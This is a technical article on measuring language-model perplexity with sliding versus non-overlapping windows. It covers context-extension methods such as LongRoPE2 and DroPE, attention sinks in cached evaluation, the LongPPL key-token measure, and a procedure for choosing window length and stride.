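LongRoPE2 finds the limit by evolutionary search, which tries many sets of slowdown factors and varies the best ones. It ranks the sets by perplexity only on "needles", the answer tokens that depend on distant text. In Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with T = 2,048, the first pair that does not complete a turn within the training length is pair 31, but the search moved the limit to pair 25, which completes about 2.7 turns by the usual formula.

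The model then trains on 10 billion tokens with two encodings, the original for short documents and the rescaled one for long documents. This protects performance on short inputs. When Shang and colleagues extended Phi3-mini to 128,000 tokens with older methods, its MMLU score fell by 7.6 points with YaRN and 4.3 with NTK-aware scaling. With LongRoPE2, Llama 3 8B kept over 98.5% of its short-context performance and reached an effective length of 128,000 tokens on RULER. The evidence for the longer window comes from tasks like those in RULER, not from sliding or non-overlapping perplexity.

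A model of this kind switches to the rescaled encoding when the input is longer than T, so it has two loss-by-position curves. A tester can't calculate its score on a long window from losses measured on a short one. The same is true of "dynamic" versions of YaRN and NTK-aware scaling, which adjust the slowdown to the length of each input.

A newer repair weakens the slow pairs instead of slowing them. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this with a gradual cut-off, because a sharp one introduces its own distortions, and reports gains at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens.

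### Removing the position encoding

Gelberg and colleagues' method, DroPE, removes RoPE after the model has learned to use it, then continues training without any position encoding on sequences no longer than T. They first tried it on a model with about 500 million parameters, which trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE and 2 billion without. Its validation perplexity at the training length matched that of a model that kept RoPE for all 16 billion. A model that never had a position encoding did worse, so RoPE seems to help early in training.

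For windows longer than T, their main results are retrieval scores rather than perplexities. The table gives the percentage of successful trials at twice the training length.

| Model | Several questions | One key among many | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, no repair | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
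| YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE did best on all three tasks but still failed most trials. It also worked on existing models. With DroPE and 20 billion tokens of extra training, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long question-answering and summarisation tasks. Without extra training, it averaged 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 with YaRN. This comparison gives DroPE an advantage, because the other two methods are normally combined with further training on long sequences. DroPE may also have a length limit, since the model without position encodings in the 2024 study described earlier collapsed at about 1.2 times its training length.

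### What current models use

Position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and the first version of YaRN date from 2023, when the best-known open models had windows of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Wu and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that RoPE and its variants are still widely used in long-context models. Developers now usually rescale the rotations and then continue training on long sequences near the end of pretraining.

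In an early example, InternLM2's developers used about 9% of the training steps to extend the context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and raised the rotary base from 50,000 to 1,000,000 (*InternLM2 Technical Report*, 2024). Half of the data in that stage was still shorter than 4,096 tokens. More recently, *Beyond Real* trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens at a length of 4,000 and another 5 billion at 32,000. Llama 3.1's long-context stage was much larger. Shang and colleagues put it at 800 billion tokens and say that it used YaRN, yet the model's RULER score still dropped sharply beyond 64,000 tokens.

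### A gain with several possible causes

In pull request 60 of the Parameter Golf contest, notapplica (2026) trained a model on sequences of 1,024 tokens and evaluated it at 2,048 with NTK-aware scaling. The first version reached 1.2160 bits per byte, improving on the contest baseline's 1.2244. But it also changed the embedding initialization and how the layers combined their inputs, so the score alone does not show that the longer window helped.

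Even if the window produced the whole gain of 0.0084, the edge might still have been weak. In the contest model that Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed, switching to a sliding window at W = 1,024 lowered the score by 0.032. If the loss had simply stayed level beyond position 1,024, doubling a non-overlapping window would have lowered the score by half of that, or 0.016, through the weaker early token curse alone. The gain in pull request 60 was about half as large. (This assumes that its first version used non-overlapping windows, which is likely, since the sliding window appears only in the last one.)

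Later versions added a layer, weight decay and more precise embedding storage, shortened the extended window to 1,408 tokens, and scored 1.2000. In the final version, notapplica dropped NTK-aware scaling and used a sliding window of 1,024 tokens with a stride of 64. The other listed changes stayed the same, and the score fell to 1.1748. Staying within the training length and overlapping the windows apparently helped much more than extending the window had.

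### Keeping the window within the training length

If W is no greater than T, the input contains no positions, angles or distances that are new to the model, and its score at the original length doesn't change. The tester can also set W below T if the model predicts poorly at the window edge even within the training length. This was true of the briefly retrained rotary model described earlier, which predicted better with half of its 32,000-token window.

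The drawback is that the model loses all text more than W tokens back, and how much this matters depends on the text. In Chen and colleagues' sliding tests on PG-19, the original LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.20 at 2,048 tokens, and the interpolated and retrained model had 6.95 at 8,192, a difference in loss of 0.035. On Proof-pile, the perplexities were 2.77 and 2.39, a difference in loss of 0.15. Longer context may help more on Proof-pile because mathematical texts often return to definitions and notation from much earlier.

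A model cannot succeed at a task that depends on one distant fact if its window is too short to include that fact. Even with a longer window, low perplexity does not guarantee success. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) further trained Baichuan2-7B on 32,000-token sequences with a range of rotary bases. Perplexity stayed low with all of them, but retrieval accuracy fell significantly when the base was too small.

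## How should a tester choose the window and stride, and read the score?

A tester cannot tell from a single sliding-window score whether a model predicts badly everywhere or only at the window edge. To find out, the tester needs to score the same model on the same text several times, changing one setting at a time.

### The procedure

1. Find the training length, T, and the training schedule. A model's configuration file usually gives the longest input the model accepts, which may be longer than any sequence it trained on. If training had stages, calculate what share of the predictions came from the last positions, and check whether the long sequences held long documents or many short ones.
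2. Measure the loss-by-position curve, l(k), on sequences of 2T tokens, or T if the model accepts no more. With T = 2,048, 256 sequences give 16,384 predictions for every 64 neighbouring positions. If the losses have a standard deviation of 3 and are roughly independent, the average over those positions has a standard error of about 0.02.
3. Score the test text with W = T and a short stride, such as T/16. Repeat with a longer stride, such as T/2.
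4. Keep the short stride and change the window to T/2, 2T and 4T.
5. Run non-overlapping evaluation with the same windows.
6. Report T, W, S, both kinds of score, and how the code treats the first and last windows.

If the model treats position k the same way in every window, the curve from step 2 should predict the later scores for windows up to 2T. A clear mismatch suggests a mistake in the code or a position encoding that changes with window length. The later steps are still worth running because they cover the whole test text and allow comparison with published results.

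In step 4, every run should score the same tokens. *Jet-Long* (2026), which presents a method for extending context, comes close to this. It always scores the 1,024 tokens that follow a context of L tokens in each of 100 PG-19 books, with L from 4,000 to 128,000. But the paper calls the window "anchored". If that means the context always starts at the same place in the book, the scored passage changes with L, and a change in the score could come from the passage instead of the context.

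The first window can also distort the comparison, because every position in it is scored, including the early ones with little context. In a 2,000-token document with W = 1,024, just over half of the predictions come from the first window, whatever the stride. Early tokens also affect the results of Hu and colleagues, who test long windows and average over every token in a book. In an 80,000-token book, raising the context limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens gives the first 32,000 tokens no extra context, so the average understates the gain for the tokens that did receive more.

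A simple remedy is to exclude the start of each document, up to the length of the longest window tested, from every score. Each run then scores the same tokens, always with a nearly full window. The tester can also compare the runs token by token, which removes most of the noise caused by some tokens being harder to predict than others.

### What the patterns mean

| Result | Likely diagnosis | Next check |
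|---|---|---|
| At W = T, the short and long strides give the same loss | The edge is level | Try longer windows |
| At W = T, the short stride gives a higher loss than the long one | The edge is weak within the training length | Score with W = T/2 |
| From T to 2T, the non-overlapping loss falls but the sliding loss rises | Predictions beyond T are worse, and the weaker early token curse hides it | Compare l(k) before and after T |
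| The same, but l(k) also rises at early positions | A change to the position encoding has harmed the whole window | Score the unmodified model at W = T |
| From T to 2T, both losses rise sharply | The model collapses beyond T | Keep W within T, or repair the model |
| The non-overlapping loss falls with W but the sliding loss stays flat | The model gains little from more distant text | Test retrieval from far back |
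| Both losses fall with W | Longer context helps on average | Find out which tokens improved |
| The sliding loss is low but retrieval fails | Easy local predictions hide the failure | Score only tokens that need distant text |

ALiBi's nearly flat sliding scores are an example of the sixth pattern. The fourth pattern matters for methods such as NTK-aware scaling. These methods change the rotations at every position, so a higher sliding loss alone does not show where the damage is.

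At W = T, the sliding loss can be lower than the non-overlapping loss even if there is a fault at the edge. For example, if the early token curse adds 0.06 to the non-overlapping loss and a fault adds 0.03 to the loss at the edge, the sliding loss will still be lower by about 0.03. Comparing two strides tests the edge more directly, because neither score includes many predictions with short context.

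Which noise matters depends on what the tester is comparing. A difference of 0.01 between two scores of one model on the same tokens can be reliable, because the weights are identical. To conclude that one training schedule produces a better edge than another, the tester needs several training runs of each.

### Gain and cost at the training length

When W equals T, a short stride can improve the score. Pull request 50 in the Parameter Golf contest kept the baseline's architecture and training settings and changed only the evaluation, from separate windows of 1,024 tokens to overlapping ones with a stride of 64. The score fell from 1.2244 to 1.1925 bits per byte.

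The gain from the stride may have been slightly larger than that difference of 0.032. The new run completed 13,450 training steps in the ten minutes allowed, against 13,780 for the baseline, and its non-overlapping score before compression was worse (1.2196 against 1.2172). Compression worsened the baseline's score by 0.0072. If it did the same to the new model's, the non-overlapping score after compression would have been 1.2268, and the sliding window would have improved on that by about 0.034.

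Evaluation time on eight H100 processors rose 4.4-fold, from about 16 seconds to 70, while the number of windows rose 16-fold. The code processed 1,024 windows at once, which probably used the processors more efficiently. The 70 seconds is about 12% of the training time, although Paudel and Sheshappanavar write that the extra passes make evaluation "rival training directly".

Pull request 50 reports scoring every token exactly once. A program that runs only full windows can miss up to S − 1 tokens at the end of the text, or 63 with a stride of 64. This hardly affects the score of a long text, but it matters more when the program scores many short documents one by one. The program can score the remaining tokens by running a shorter last window.

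*Evaluation Strategies*, an unofficial guide to the contest, reports that of about 430 entries that stated a stride, 333 used 64, 26 used 256, and 25 used 32. The guide estimates that halving the stride from 64 to 32 improves the score by less than 0.002 bits per byte. It gives no data for this estimate, but a small gain is plausible because, with W = 1,024, the change raises the average context only from 992.5 to 1,008.5 tokens. It also doubles the computation.

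A smaller stride is certain to give an equal or better score only if the loss doesn't rise towards the edge of the window. According to the guide, this is always the case, but the loss did rise slightly there in the best staged *Shortformer* model.

A stride of W/16 is therefore a reasonable start for an overall score. Finding a narrow fault requires a stride no longer than the fault is wide. Hu and colleagues needed nearly equal context for every token, so they used much shorter strides, from 10 tokens with a 2,000-token window to 400 tokens with a 64,000-token window. Each prediction after the first window then had at least 99% of the full context.

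### Conventions in common software

Hugging Face's documentation gives an example with GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model with T = 1,024, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was 19.44 without overlap between windows and 16.44 with a stride of 512.

A tester can work out the average loss in each half of the window from these two scores. With a stride of 512, nearly all the scored predictions come from the second half, so its average loss is about ln 16.44, or 2.80. The average over both halves is ln 19.44, or 2.97, so the first half averaged about 3.13, a perplexity of 23. The two scores differ by 0.17 in loss. In *Shortformer*, the difference at the same window length was only 0.06, even with a stride of 1. One likely reason is that GPT-2's training data left out Wikipedia, so the model gains more from seeing the style and formatting of the articles. Because the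 difference varies, a tester can't convert a non-overlapping score to a sliding one by subtracting a standard amount.

Hugging Face's code correctly cuts the last window off at the end of the text and scores only the tokens that no earlier window has scored. It never scores the first token of the text, which has no context. When the stride equals the window length, it also skips the first token of every later window, about one token in a thousand here.

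The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used library for testing models, does the opposite by default. It uses non-overlapping windows of the model's full context length, as its developers explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). With a context length of 2,048 tokens, a 4,500-token document would give two full windows and a last one of 404 predictions. The code puts a special token at the start of the document so it can score the first real token too.

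Biderman and colleagues give two reasons for using non-overlapping, full-length windows by default. A simple sliding window can take W/S times as much computation, and the early token curse affects a smaller share of predictions as windows get longer. They believe full-length windows balance computation against the curse and still give a standard measure. But they warn that non-overlapping evaluation favours models with longer contexts, a problem they call underdiscussed. The default suits comparisons between models with the same window length, but it is a poor choice for comparing a 2,048-token model with an 8,192-token one or for finding a weak edge.

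### A different score with the same name

Cheng, Wang and colleagues use "sliding window" in a different sense in *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026). They used their LengthBenchmark to test five Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity fell by 57% to 62% as the window grew from 16 tokens to 1,024. They conclude that sliding-window evaluation underestimates a model's ability with long contexts.

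Their windows overlap, but their formula averages the loss over all w tokens in each window and then over all the windows:

L = (1/(n − w + 1)) · Σ L_i, where L_i is the average loss over all w tokens of window i

Here n is the sequence length. Away from the ends of the text, each token is scored w times, once at every position in the window. The result averages the loss over all window positions, so it is almost the same as the non-overlapping score. It still includes the early token curse, the higher loss on tokens with little context, which sliding-window evaluation removes. With w = 16, the average prediction has only about 8 tokens of context.

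The results in LengthBenchmark fit this reading. With a window and sequence length of 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity of 13.05 with sliding windows and 13.07 without them. Scoring only the last positions would normally give a clearly lower perplexity, as it did in pull request 50. When the sequences grew to 8,192 tokens, the non-sliding perplexity fell to 10.31, while the sliding perplexity stayed at 13.05 because its window was still 1,024 tokens. The gap at 8,192 tokens therefore measures the effect of window length rather than sliding.

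Two other details call for caution. Cheng and colleagues say the Evaluation Harness uses overlapping windows, but its developers say it does not. Cheng and colleagues also report a higher (worse) perplexity at 1,024 tokens for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model (15.73) than for the 1-billion-parameter one (13.81). A larger model rarely does worse than a smaller one in the same family, so this suggests swapped labels or some other error.

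### Re-encoding the window or sliding a cache

Sliding-window evaluation runs the model from scratch on every window. Software that generates text usually avoids this by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so each new token needs little computation. Deleting the oldest entries to keep the cache at a fixed size looks like sliding a window through the text, but it can produce very different scores.

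One difference is that the model computed the remaining keys and values while it could still see the deleted tokens, so they can carry information from outside the window. Re-encoding removes that information. The other difference is that the cache loses the first tokens of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that this can ruin the predictions.

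Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. When the cache held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. The table gives perplexities for four other models on 400,000 tokens from PG-19 books, with the same total cache size across each row.

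| Model | Cache size | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the attention sink described earlier. They argue that the first tokens become the sink because every later token can attend to them during training. Deleting them removes a large part of the softmax denominator, and the attention weight shifts to other tokens in a way that did not occur in training. Re-encoding avoids this because every new window has its own first tokens, which can serve as the sink.

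StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the recent ones, and numbers them by their positions in the cache, not in the text. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 of the text, they get positions 0 to 6. On texts of 20,000 tokens, its perplexity nearly matched that of re-encoding, and it ran up to 22.2 times as fast.

That speed comparison is with re-encoding for every new token, which corresponds to a stride of 1. A text generator that re-encodes has to do this because the next token doesn't exist yet. An evaluator has the whole text in advance and can score 64 tokens per window, so re-encoding takes about 1/64 as much compute per token. Re-encoding is the safest choice. A tester who uses a cache should report that and how many initial tokens it keeps.

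The StreamingLLM experiments also give a reason to try windows shorter than the training length T. Doubling the cache from T/2 to T raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 9.08 to 9.59, Falcon's from 12.34 to 12.84 and MPT's from 14.33 to 14.99, while Pythia's hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models may not make full use of their context. The rise looks like poorer prediction near the end of the training length, but the cache itself may have contributed. Re-encoding the same text at both window lengths would separate the two causes.

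### Does a low score show use of distant text?

If the sliding loss falls as W grows, the added text improved predictions on average, but the average does not show which predictions improved or why. Repeated phrases explain part of the improvement. Hu and colleagues compared each token's improvement with how often the added text repeated the five-token phrase ending in that token. The rank correlation was between 0.31 and 0.53 for all three models and every doubling from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens.

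The first token of a word also usually gained more than the later ones. This makes sense because once a model has the first part of a name, the rest is easy to predict from nearby text.

A model that copies a name from 30,000 tokens back is using distant text, but this does not show that it can combine facts or follow an argument. The study also used only six books, and its correlations do not rule out overconfidence as another explanation. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information.

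A more targeted measure comes from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Their LongPPL is the perplexity on "key tokens" alone. To find these, a separate evaluator model predicts each token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from only the last K tokens. A token counts as key if it meets two conditions:

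ln p_long − ln p_short > 2

ln p_long > −2

The first condition requires the full context to make the correct token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires a probability above 0.135 with the full context, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50 is a key token. One that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 increases by the same factor but fails the second condition, and one that rises from 0.40 to 0.60 fails the first.

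Fang and colleagues checked the two conditions on a retrieval test where they knew which tokens depended on distant text. Together, the conditions separated those tokens from the others with 98.2% accuracy. In ordinary government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition, so an average over all tokens consists mostly of predictions that gain little from distant text.

They then calculated both measures for a range of long-context models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with K = 4,096, and compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

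| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

These models differ in training data, size and design, so ordinary perplexity might have failed for reasons unrelated to context length. Results from the 26 OlmPool models of Bertsch and colleagues largely rule this out, because those models shared their data and training recipe, and LongPPL still followed their long-context scores far better than ordinary loss did. Bertsch and colleagues also measured perplexity on 11 kinds of text before extending the models' context. Perplexity on WikiText was the best predictor, explaining 39% of the variation in later long-context scores. Perplexity on academic texts and code, where one might expect distant context to matter most, explained between 1% and 20%.

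LongPPL needs an evaluator model that handles long contexts well. Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well in this role as a model with 72 billion parameters, but when Fang and colleagues let each model choose its own key tokens, the measure no longer distinguished good models from bad ones. Because the evaluator chooses the key tokens, LongPPL also leaves out any token that only a better model could predict from distant text.

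LongPPL is noisy when a text has few key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that the estimate often became unstable, with occasional extreme values, for texts with fewer than ten key tokens, and excludes such texts. If a text has five key tokens, one with a probability of 0.00001 adds 2.3 to the average loss and multiplies perplexity by ten. LongPPL is also a poor choice for short texts. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which studies short written reasoning, two versions of it had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

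Researchers disagree about whether choosing better tokens is enough. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which long-context perplexity failed to track comprehension, but concludes from LongPPL and one other study that perplexity is an effective indicator. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues argue in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) that perplexity itself is part of the problem.

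Veličković and colleagues prove that if a transformer of a common type can copy some endless string of bits with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss approaches zero. This can happen because one wrong bit in a long string hardly changes the average. If a model gives the correct final bit of a 1,000-bit string a probability of 0.001 and predicts the other 999 almost perfectly, the average loss is only about 0.007. They accept that LongPPL may avoid this problem, since it averages over far fewer tokens.

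Their other objection applies even to a single prediction. Perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. For a model that chooses between two options, is right a share a of the time and always gives its choice a probability c, the average loss is

−a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61. One that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.93, because each of its rare errors adds a large loss. The less accurate model would therefore have the better (lower) perplexity.

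Hu and colleagues found that longer inputs make models more confident, whether or not they are right, so the sliding loss could change with the window length W while the number of correct predictions stays the same. To check, the tester can also record how often the correct token gets the highest probability, which needs no extra forward passes. To test whether a model uses distant text, the best approach is to choose the key tokens once with a strong evaluator, score those same tokens at every window length, and run a retrieval test as well. If the loss on those tokens falls as W grows and retrieval also improves, the model is very probably using the distant text.
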